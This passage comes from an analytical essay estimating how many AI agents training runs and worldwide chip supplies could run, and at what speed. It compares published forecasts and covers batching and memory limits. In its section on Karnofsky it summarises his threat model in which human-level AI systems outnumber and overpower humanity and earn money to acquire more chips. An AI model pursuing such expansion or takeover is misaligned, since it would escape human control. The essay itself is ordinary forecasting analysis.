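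People also lose time to slow software. In *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers five operating systems, human users needed 89 steps per task on macOS and 46 on Android, but the Android tasks took longer, at 207 seconds against 165. Apps and pages take the same time to load for people and models.

### Steps that don't speed up

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

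overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking and writing take up 80 percent of a research project's time, and waiting for experiments takes up the other 20 percent. If the thinking and writing become 2.5 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.9 times as fast. If they become 14 times as fast, the project becomes 3.9 times as fast, and at 30 times it becomes 4.4 times as fast. Even if the thinking and writing took no time, the waiting would limit the project to five times its original speed.

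The limit already matters for computer use. Writing tokens took up an estimated 25 to 39 percent of Astra's time on OSWorld. If OpenAI made only the writing 14 times as fast, Astra would finish these tasks just 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast.

The law assumes that speeding up one part leaves the others unchanged, which isn't always true. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection between the agent and the desktop, which cut the computer's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. Astra's average time should have fallen from 89.5 seconds to about 77, but it rose to 99. With the faster connection, screenshots arrived before the programs had finished responding. The agent had not learned to wait a tenth of a second, so it saw an outdated screen and had to look again.

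Changes in the rest of the work can also help. OpenAI reports that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. It expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day. This is possible only if the experiments themselves are short or the model's work currently takes up much of the night.

AI research is a good test of how much waiting matters because many of its experiments take a long time to run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much thinking. The company would have enough extra computing power to run the copies, but its computing power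 for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most thought the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. If we treat all of the 900-fold increase as speed, which is generous, Amdahl's law implies that the share of the work that would not speed up at all is about half in the low estimate and about 5 percent in the high one.

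I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

The interviews took place in March 2024, before reasoning models or capable agents existed. The five researchers, whom Forethought found through its own contacts, probably expect faster progress than most. The scenario also combines speed with numbers, so it can't show what speed would do alone.

Several researchers thought that fast, tireless AI colleagues would get more out of each experiment by catching bugs, stopping hopeless runs early and choosing better questions. Small experiments would gain the most, because they take longer to program than to run. But small experiments can miss methods that work only at large scale. One researcher doubted that training with human feedback, which helped GPT-3 and GPT-4, would have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models might have dropped it. Another said that robotics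 data has to come from machines moving in the real world, and suggested that fast AIs should focus on building laboratories that return results sooner.

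## How many copies one training run makes possible

A company that has just trained a model has access to enough chips to run a great many copies of it, because training takes far more operations than running one copy. Published estimates of the resulting workforce range from a million very fast copies to several hundred million at ordinary human speed. The estimates differ mostly on how much computation future models will need to run and how many tokens equal a person's work.

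### From training compute to tokens

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Two of the six come from processing the token just as the model would when running. The training program then works backwards through the layers to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, because every layer needs one set of corrections for its own parameters and another to pass back to the layer before it. For a model with N active parameters and D tokens of training data,

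training compute ≈ 6ND

running compute ≈ 2N per token

tokens the training compute could generate ≈ 6ND / 2N = 3D

The compute used to train a model could generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a larger model needs proportionally more compute per token both to train and to run.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and generating each token takes 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>, so the same amount of computation could generate 45 trillion tokens. By Denain and colleagues' thinking-speed yardstick, an eight-hour day of human work equals about 243,000 tokens before rounding, so the total equals about 185 million days of work. If training took 100 days, the same chips could do as much work as 1.85 million people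 working every day. By the task-cost yardstick, which is based on GPT-5, they would match only 56,000 to 560,000 people.

About 2,600 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed could do this training in 100 days. Training a model ten times as large on the same data in the same time would take 26,000 chips, and the company would still have the same number of workers.

These workers are human-equivalents, and there are far fewer copies. Generating 45 trillion tokens in 100 days means generating 5.2 million a second. If each copy wrote 60 tokens a second, which is typical of the best models in 2026, about 87,000 copies would be running at once. Measured by thinking speed, each copy would do the work of 21 people, because it writes seven times as fast as a person thinks and works 24 hours a day instead of eight.

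The length of the training run matters too. A company that spreads the same training over 200 days needs only half as many chips, so it ends up with half as many workers. The number of workers grows with the amount of training data but not with the number of parameters. If a company increases its training compute 100-fold by using ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and the run takes the same time, it ends up with ten times as many workers.

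The derivation doesn't depend on how good the model is. A model too weak to do useful work can run in as many copies as a brilliant one trained on the same amount of data. So as soon as a model can do a particular job, the company can run many copies of it without needing a separate breakthrough.

### Correcting the simple estimate

The calculation assumes that chips work as efficiently when generating text as they do in training, but generation leaves more of their arithmetic capacity idle. AI 2027's forecast assumes that a company serving customers uses about 10 percent of its chips' maximum arithmetic speed, compared with 30 to 40 percent in training. With those figures, the workforce is three to four times smaller, equivalent to about 460,000 to 620,000 people, measured by thinking speed.

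Running the model at lower precision recovers some of the loss, since an H100 does eight-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. But the copies also have to process input, and each new input token takes about as many operations as an output token, although the chips handle input far more efficiently.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers reward its successes, complicates the estimate further because the model has to generate its attempts before developers can train it on them. Each token takes 2N operations to generate and another 6N to train on. That is enough computation to generate four tokens later, compared with three for a token of ordinary training. The difference is larger in chip time. If generation runs at 10 percent efficiency and training at 40 percent, the time spent on one token of ordinary training would generate 0.75 tokens, and the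 time spent on one token of reinforcement learning would generate 1.75.

AI 2027's forecast puts this later stage of training at 40 percent of all training compute in 2024, 60 percent in 2026 and 95 percent by the second half of 2027. At the 2026 share, the whole of training takes 2.5 times as much compute as the first stage alone. A company could do this by running the same chips for 250 days instead of 100, which would leave it with no more chips or workers than before. Or it could finish within 100 days on 2.5 times as many chips and have 2.5 times as many workers afterwards.

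Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length before they answer, which raises the number of tokens per task. The task-cost yardstick already includes these extra tokens because GPT-5 is a reasoning model, but the thinking-speed yardstick does not.

The last correction is for other uses of a company's chips. In the same forecast, training runs use 40 percent of the leading company's compute from 2024 to 2026. The rest goes to serving customers, generating training data, experiments and other internal work. If the company used all its chips to run copies, it would have 2.5 times as many for them as it used for training. But in the forecast, it uses only about 6 percent of its compute to run AI researchers in 2027, partly because more researchers would be of little use without more compute for their experiments.

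| Assumption, for the 15-trillion-token example | Workers by thinking speed | Workers by task cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training chips only, generation as efficient as training | 1.85 million | 56,000 to 560,000 |
| Training chips only, generation three to four times less efficient | 460,000 to 620,000 | 14,000 to 190,000 |
| Same, but on all of the company's chips | 1.2 to 1.5 million | 35,000 to 470,000 |
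| Same, but on 6 percent of the company's chips | 69,000 to 93,000 | 2,100 to 28,000 |

The last two rows assume that training used 40 percent of the company's chips and that all of them are equally suitable for running the model. Even the smallest number of copies in the table would make a sizeable research organisation, but the largest is almost 900 times as big, for the same model.

### Karnofsky: brains and hundreds of millions of copies

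One of the best-known estimates comes from Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), which argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering us. Karnofsky imagined a system, developed around 2036, that could do whatever a person working remotely can do. He estimated that the computing used to train it would be enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

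Karnofsky's numbers come from a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the cost of human-level AI, partly from the computing power of the brain. He assumed 10<sup>30</sup> operations for training and 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run one copy. At that rate, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or a little over 300 million years.

The calculation assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate and changing nothing else lowers the count to about 30 million copies. Karnofsky argues that using central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, presumably because human-level AI would then arrive later and take more computing power to train.

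The choice of a year is also arbitrary. A developer that did the training in 100 days would have enough chips to run more than a billion copies at once.

### Amodei: millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He assumed that the chips used to train a model that capable could run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

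He based the speed on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He noted that larger models tend to be slower and better chips faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. He did not calculate the number of copies, and said only that it matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

The speed advantage depends heavily on what counts as human speed. A model that writes a page of 300 to 500 words in 20 seconds produces 20 to 33 tokens a second. That is far faster than anyone can write, but only 2.4 to 4 times the rate at which Denain and colleagues assume people think. By the task-cost yardstick, the model works at about human speed at best.

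Amodei repeated this claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). According to Fortune (2026), he argued that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years and compared it to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Five million copies working at ten times human speed would be one way to get that number.

### Aschenbrenner: 100 million researchers from API prices

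In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated how many automated AI researchers a leading company could run in 2027. He started from a fleet equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips. He thought that training clusters alone would amount to more than 10 million A100-equivalents, and that the fleets for running models should be much larger.

He used prices to estimate how many tokens the chips could generate. An A100 cost about $1 an hour to rent, and $1 bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo. At that rate, about 30 million chips would generate about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which gave roughly 200 million human-equivalents working day and night. He reserved half of the chips for experiments, which left 100 million human-equivalents.

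One of the estimate's two main assumptions is that a token from a system as good as an expert researcher will cost no more than a token from GPT-4 Turbo. Aschenbrenner pointed out that GPT-4 already cost less than GPT-3 had at its release. If companies divide extra training compute between parameters and data in the usual way, the compute needed to run a model grows only with the square root of the compute used to train it, and he expected better algorithms to offset that growth.

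The other is 100 tokens a minute, which he called a rough order of magnitude. It is about a fifth of the rate used by Denain and colleagues. For each hour of human work on METR's tasks, GPT-5 needed 17 to 167 times as many tokens as Aschenbrenner's figure implies. At that rate, half a trillion tokens an hour would match only 0.5 to 5 million people working around the clock. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that future systems would use more tokens to think, but believed his conversion already accounted for this.

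His throughput figure, however, looks cautious. It works out to about 9 tokens a second per chip, and an API price includes the seller's margin as well as the cost of the chips.

### AI 2027: a million copies on 6 percent of the chips

AI 2027's forecast has the most detailed calculation of the four. It predicts that by the end of 2027, the leading company will have compute equivalent to about 15 million H100s and will use 6 percent of it to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed.

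The forecast of a million copies depends on the company's best model shrinking during 2027 from the equivalent of 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, while improving from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any person. The forecast attributes this to AI systems that speed up AI research, so anyone who doubts such a large speedup has reason to doubt the million copies too. It also assumes that the company will have designed its own chip, with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100.

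The forecast's summary gives a million copies, each producing 500 words (about 670 tokens) a second, but its table for the last quarter of 2027 gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each. Total output in the table is about 40 percent of that in the summary. Part of the gap may arise because one set of figures is an average over the quarter and the other is for the end of it.

The forecast also calculates speeds from memory bandwidth without checking whether the chips could do the arithmetic. At two operations per parameter, a million copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model writing 670 tokens a second would need about 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. The company has set aside the equivalent of a million H100s, which can do at most 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second at eight-bit precision. Four-bit arithmetic could close the gap, but only if the chips ran at two thirds of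 their maximum speed, far above the 10 percent the same forecast assumes for serving customers. The smaller figures in its table are easier to believe.

### Why the estimates differ

The published figures are in different units, so the table below converts them into the equivalent number of people working eight-hour days, assuming the copies run 24 hours a day.

| Estimate | As published | Computing power used | Workers by thinking speed | Workers by task cost |
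|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | several hundred million copies for a year | one training run of 10<sup>30</sup> operations | about 950 million, from brain comparisons | cannot be converted |
| Amodei | millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | a training cluster of about 2027 | 30 to 300 million per million copies | 0.9 to 91 million per million copies |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million human-equivalents | half of about 30 million A100-equivalents | about 50 million | 1.5 to 15 million |
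| AI 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | 6 percent of one company's compute, end of 2027 | about 240 million | 7 to 72 million |

Aschenbrenner's published estimate of the AI workforce is 100 million, twice AI 2027's 50 million. But AI 2027 assumes that people think at about 800 tokens a minute, eight times Aschenbrenner's figure. When both estimates are converted to the same human thinking speed, Aschenbrenner's workforce is about a fifth as large as AI 2027's.

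All of these workforces are much larger than the 1.85 million in the worked example, mainly because they come from a later period with far more computing power. AI 2027's forecast includes a training run of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations that finishes in early 2027, about 2,200 times the size of the one in the example. The extra computing doesn't translate directly into extra workers, because the number of workers also depends on how much computing the resulting model needs to run.

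A hypothetical training run uses 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations over 100 days, and generation is assumed to be as efficient as training. If the company follows a common rule of thumb and uses 20 tokens of data per parameter, the model has 41 trillion parameters and the workforce is about 100 million, measured by thinking speed. If each copy instead needs the brain's estimated 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the workforce is about 70 million. If the model stays at 100 billion active parameters, as in the first example, the workforce measured by thinking speed is about 41 billion.

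The last case is hard to believe because, by the 3D rule, it would need over 300 quadrillion tokens of training data, or reinforcement learning on a comparable scale. Karnofsky's estimate has a milder version of the same problem. If one of his copies thinks at the speed assumed by Denain and colleagues, his figures correspond to a model with about 6 trillion parameters trained on 28 quadrillion tokens. Aschenbrenner puts a large public collection of web text, with duplicates removed, at around 30 trillion tokens. The rest would most plausibly have to come from text that models generate while practising.

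The number of copies a company can run also depends on how the system reaches human level. A company can often get the same ability from a weaker model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. This could bring human-level work forward by a year or two, but if each task takes 100 times as many tokens, the first workforce will be 100 times smaller than one would estimate from the training run. The shortage might not last, since reducing token use would be an obvious early task for the copies.

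A model that kept learning from its work by training on everything it wrote would need 6N operations per token on top of the 2N for writing, which would cut the number of copies to a quarter.

### More chips than the training cluster

Counting only the training chips makes sense for the first weeks after a model is finished. After that, the company may be able to get more chips. Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes that systems that do valuable work can earn money to buy or rent hardware, which could quickly take their numbers into the billions.

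The market for rented chips makes this more plausible. If a model can do any remote job, running it earns more per chip than almost any other use, so the model's owner can outbid other customers. If several companies had such models, competition would raise the rental price, but the chips would still end up running AI workers. Someone who stole the model's parameters could also run it on any suitable hardware, so the developer's budget would no longer limit the number of copies.

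AI 2027 forecasts that each training run by its leading company will use between about 2.4 and 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time. If so, running the model on every AI chip in the world would support a workforce roughly 20 to 40 times as large as the training run's chips could support alone. That increase is smaller than the uncertainty about how many tokens a day of work requires.

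Acquiring the world's chips and putting them to use would also take time. Cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts, and employers would need time to find work for millions of copies. A government might also forbid the company to run the model on anyone else's machines. A company that could outbid the whole world for chips would already have transformed the economy, so the world's chip supply is a poor basis for estimating how many copies it could run on the first day.

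### Paying to run what you have trained

The opposite objection is that a company may have spent its whole budget on training. The 3D rule shows how large a workforce the company could run if it had the same amount of computing again. A company that owns its chips can keep using them after training and pay only for power and upkeep, but one that rents by the hour has to pay for the computing again. If it has spent 99 percent of its budget on training, it can afford only about one percent of the workforce that the rule implies.

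This matters less if the model is good. Investors who paid for the training when success was uncertain would probably pay as much again to use a model that worked. Because computing gets cheaper, the same money would soon run more copies.

The copies also cost little compared with what they could earn. In the worked example, renting 2,600 H100s at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about $125,000 a day. Even allowing for the lower efficiency of generation and the task-cost yardstick, that is enough to run 14,000 to 190,000 workers, at between 70 cents and $9 each per day. A model with ten times the active parameters would cost ten times as much per worker, still well below a software engineer's pay. Finding enough work that the model can do reliably would be harder, since the same chips could instead serve existing customers or train its successor.

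## How many AI agents existing and planned chips can run

Chip sales are a firmer starting point than a hypothetical training run. Epoch AI's October 2025 figure of 7 million human-equivalents is based on OpenAI's hardware and usage alone. A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated that the chips made worldwide from 2025 through 2027 could provide as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

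### OpenAI's chips in 2025

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways, the first of which started from hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and that about 44 percent of them, or 480,000, were running models rather than training them. At 5 to 30 percent of their maximum speed, those chips could do about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so that is enough for between 10 and 100 trillion tokens.

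The second method started from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025 and, at its rate of growth, would have reached about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for software that calls OpenAI's models directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

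Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by the thinking-speed yardstick of 240,000 tokens per worker gives about 80 million workers. The task-cost yardstick of 800,000 to 8 million tokens gives 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That median implies 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, well inside the task-cost range, so the thinking-speed yardstick seems to have mainly raised the upper end of the interval.

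Seven million is over three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But the usage method counts tokens that OpenAI was already generating, mostly for people using ChatGPT, so the company could not have moved all 7 million AI workers to other tasks, even ones GPT-5 could do, without cutting off its customers.

By the brain comparison, the same computing power would match only about 100,000 workers. That is one-seventieth of 7 million, although the article gives the difference as about 500-fold. Even 100,000 workers would be ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000.

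### Chips made through 2027

Li and Bye start from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to an AI chip's processor, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They use projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build. Then they multiply that number by how many agents one such chip can run at once. They count one session running continuously in a program such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex as one agent.

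A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees. The range of 140 to 700 million employees therefore equals about 33 to 170 million agents using the most capable models. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

Anyone with the hardware can measure how many agents a chip supports if the model's parameters are public. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens per request. The test doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the service misses a speed target, then finds the highest number that still meets it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the easiest target requires at least 20 tokens a second on three quarters of requests and a first token within 10 seconds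 on 95 percent of them. The hardest requires 180 tokens a second and a first token within 3 seconds.

Using serving benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Li and Bye calculate that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. That is 11 to 58 times as many agents as the chips could run using the most capable models. Outsiders can't run these benchmarks on closed models, so the lower range, for the most capable models, depends on indirect evidence.

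The estimate also implies a price for an agent's time. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of 33 million agents would work about 58 billion hours in a year, and a fifth of 170 million would work about 300 billion. Customers would therefore pay about $45 an hour if the lower revenue goes with the lower number of agents, and about $18 if the higher revenue goes with the higher number. Both prices are below the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for a software engineer in 2025.

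Counting hours treats an agent's hour as equal to a person's. By the task-cost yardstick, an agent running at 60 tokens a second works at between a fifth of human speed and twice human speed, so one for one is a reasonable middle value, but only for work the agent can do properly. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, tried real tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

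Li and Bye's range of 140 to 700 million workers is far above the 2025 estimate of 7 million, but it implies fewer workers per chip. The 2025 estimate works out at about 15 human-equivalents for each H100-equivalent OpenAI was using to run models. AI 2027 forecast that the world would have about 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and on that many chips Li and Bye's range is only 1.4 to 7 workers each. The two methods count different things, but agents' long contexts probably explain part of the drop, since they take up much more of a chip's memory than a typical chat. Some chips may also sit unused until companies build data centres for them.

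### Why agent capacity outgrew computing power

The number of agents that all the AI chips sold so far could run rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Allowing for uncertainty about sales, the 90 percent range is 4.2 to 5.1. The chips' combined peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic rose only 2.6-fold. Both growth figures come from Epoch AI's work on its Inference Performance Index, which a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes.

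The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and speed, the links between chips, and how well the chip handles low-precision numbers.

By a rough calculation that considers only memory, the number of agents per chip varies widely between systems. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) imply that it also stores about 35 kilobytes per token of context, so an agent with 262,000 tokens of context needs about 9 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for 68 agents after the parameters are loaded, or between 8 and 9 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, enough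 for about 2,200 agents, or 30 per chip. A GB300 has twice the memory of an H200 but can hold 3.6 times as many agents, because more chips share one copy of the parameters.

Faster memory and faster links widen the gap further. On the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, far more than its advantage in peak arithmetic. GB300s belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which by mid-2026 made up only half of the world's peak computing power but about 73 percent of its capacity for running agents. This capacity grew so quickly mainly because Nvidia's sales were shifting to Blackwell from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

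These are calculated capacities, and real services fall short of them. In a check with the open model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the throughput that the index predicted. If all chips fell short by the same proportion, the number of agents would be lower but the growth rate would stay the same. But software for new chips is often less mature, so the true growth may have been somewhat slower.

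Growth in the total capacity for agents will probably slow. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If sales continued to grow at that rate, growth in the total would also fall towards 3.3-fold a year, because recent chips soon make up most of the stock. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's next chip, the Vera Rubin VR200, will have only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

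Nvidia claims a much larger gain, with Vera Rubin delivering up to 30 times the throughput of GB300 systems per megawatt when each user receives 160 tokens a second from DeepSeek V4 Pro. This figure is a best case from the company selling the chips, and the older system may be able to serve few users at that speed. The figure also measures output per megawatt, so it doesn't directly contradict Epoch AI's estimate per chip.

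Other measures have grown at different rates:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that all chips sold could run | year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times |
| Peak eight-bit speed of all chips sold | year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth of chips shipped | long-run trend | 4.0 to 4.5 times |
| World stock in H100-equivalents | 2025 | about 3 times |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5 times |
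| OpenAI's computing power | 2024 and 2025 | about 4 times |
| Tokens processed by Google, and by all providers | year to spring 2026 | about 10 times |

The bandwidth figure comes from Epoch AI, which multiplied each chip's bandwidth by the number shipped. The fifth row, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is equivalent to doubling every nine months. Newspapers sometimes misstate what is doubling. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world has about 20 million AI chips and will have 200 million by the end of 2028. The original figures were almost certainly in H100-equivalents, the unit of computing power used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. One new chip can count as several H100-equivalents.

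### How many tokens the chips could produce

Epoch AI's article on a possible shortage of computing power estimates how many tokens the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have produced. These roughly 3.4 million chips had about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that every chip runs Kimi K2.6, and it depends on whether arithmetic or reading from memory takes longer for a given request. Comparing the results with 111 real benchmark runs lowered the estimate for one rack of GB200s from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

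The number of agents the chips can run depends heavily on how long the requests are. The last two columns below assume that each copy writes at the article's minimum speed of 35 tokens a second, and that Kimi K2.6 uses as many tokens per task as GPT-5.

| Input tokens per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies writing at once | Workers by task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
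| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 5 to 54 million |

The last row is probably too low for agents, because the calculation is based on processing all the input afresh for every request, while agents mostly reuse stored results. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, cached prompts supply over 85 percent of the tokens agents use, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

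Reported use is far below this supply. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, of which Google accounts for 1.2 billion. If these totals include input, as Google's very likely does, the Blackwell chips alone could have handled 13 to 36 times as many tokens.

Companies use many AI chips for training and experiments, and some leading models may need far more computation than Kimi K2.6, so the apparent 13-fold surplus does not mean that most chips are idle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which would be surprising in a market with a large surplus. Even if the surplus were real, it would last less than two and a half years, because token use was growing about tenfold a year and supply about 3.4-fold.

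### Who controls the chips, and what they run

No single company could run all the agents in these estimates. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. Adding the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably still left the total under half. The rest went to smaller developers, open models and other systems, such as those that select the posts and advertisements people see.

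Suppose a company has 15 percent of the world's computing power and uses 44 percent of that share to run models, as OpenAI did in 2025. It could then run about 6.6 percent of Li and Bye's 33 to 170 million agents, or 2.2 to 11 million.

The leading companies' share of the world's computing power is growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a combined 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than chip production. Epoch AI calculates that to continue growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

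The groups of agents that companies have described so far are far smaller. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Even 2.2 million agents would make 220 groups of that size, though Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents increases speed more than ability.

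Use by agents is growing very quickly from this low base. On OpenRouter, agents averaged 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Agents overtook people only in February, and their use has grown 14-fold since then. OpenRouter is just one platform, and it guesses which traffic comes from agents using patterns such as how often a user's software calls other programs. Most of those tokens are repeated input, so they represent much less work than the total suggests. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI. That growth can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

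It is less clear whether customers will pay for tens of millions of agents. Li and Bye calculate that if the leading developers' revenues continue to grow fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. This is less than half of even the lower estimate of what a fifth of the chips could earn at current prices. Falling prices could close the gap without leaving chips idle, because customers could use many more agents for the same money. If demand for agents doesn't grow that much, the industry will have built capacity for far more agents than customers can use.

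## How the same chips trade speed, numbers and quality

A company can use the same chips to run a few copies of a model quickly, run many copies slowly, or let each copy reason for longer. It can't maximize all three at once, because they use the same memory and processing time. So an estimate of how many agents the world's chips could run means little unless it also includes their speed and how long they reason.

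### Serving many users at once

When chips serve several users, they process one token for each of them in the same pass through the model. Engineers call this batching. The chips read each layer's parameters once and apply them to everyone's tokens, but every user has a different stored context, which they have to read separately. Each extra user therefore makes the pass longer:

time per pass ≈ (parameter bytes + users × context bytes) / memory bandwidth + exchange time

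Each user gets one token per pass, so everyone's speed falls as users join. Total throughput still rises, because each pass produces more tokens.

The table applies the formula to the eight H100s from the earlier examples, running a model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each. It assumes that exchanges between chips take 1 millisecond per pass, and that each user has 100,000 tokens of context at 60 kilobytes per token, close to DeepSeek-V3's figure. The chips' memory has room for about 90 such users.

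| Users at once | Time per pass (ms) | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 202 | 202 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 153 | 1,230 |
| 32 | 11.9 | 84 | 2,690 |
| 90 | 24.9 | 40 | 3,620 |

These speeds are calculated, and real systems fall short of them, but they show that some speedups sacrifice far more throughput than others. Going from 90 users to 32 doubles each user's speed and reduces total throughput by only a quarter. Going from 32 users to one multiplies the remaining user's speed by another 2.4 and cuts the remaining throughput by over 90 percent. A moderate speedup can sacrifice fairly little throughput, which may help explain why OpenAI charges only twice the standard price for Astra's fast mode.

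Long contexts cause most of the slowdown. If each user had only 1,000 tokens of context, all 90 could get about 200 tokens a second, and the chips would produce five times as much in total. Agents carry long contexts, so they cost much more to serve than people asking short questions.

Memory set a similar limit in tests on real hardware. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips with 384 coding sessions at once, and on eight B200s with 196. Each B300 has only 50 percent more memory than a B200, but the eight B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of context, compared with 22 million on the B200s, because the parameters take up the same space on both and all of the extra memory can hold users' context. The older H200 was competitive with the B200 on cost when it served few users, but it ran out of memory when it served many.

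Operators can also raise throughput by making people wait. In the same tests, one set-up using chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD held new requests back for up to 30 passes to process fuller batches. Throughput rose a little, but the wait for the first token rose sharply. This is why Artificial Analysis first sets targets for speed and waiting time, then counts how many agents a system can run at each target.

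### Buying quality with tokens

A model that writes more reasoning tokens before it answers usually solves more hard problems. The clearest early evidence was a chart that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computing per problem raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 percent to about 80 percent, or roughly 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

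Extra time improves quality much less near the top of a model's range of settings. Astra's highest setting, for instance, doubles its writing time and adds two points to its score on Artificial Analysis' main index.

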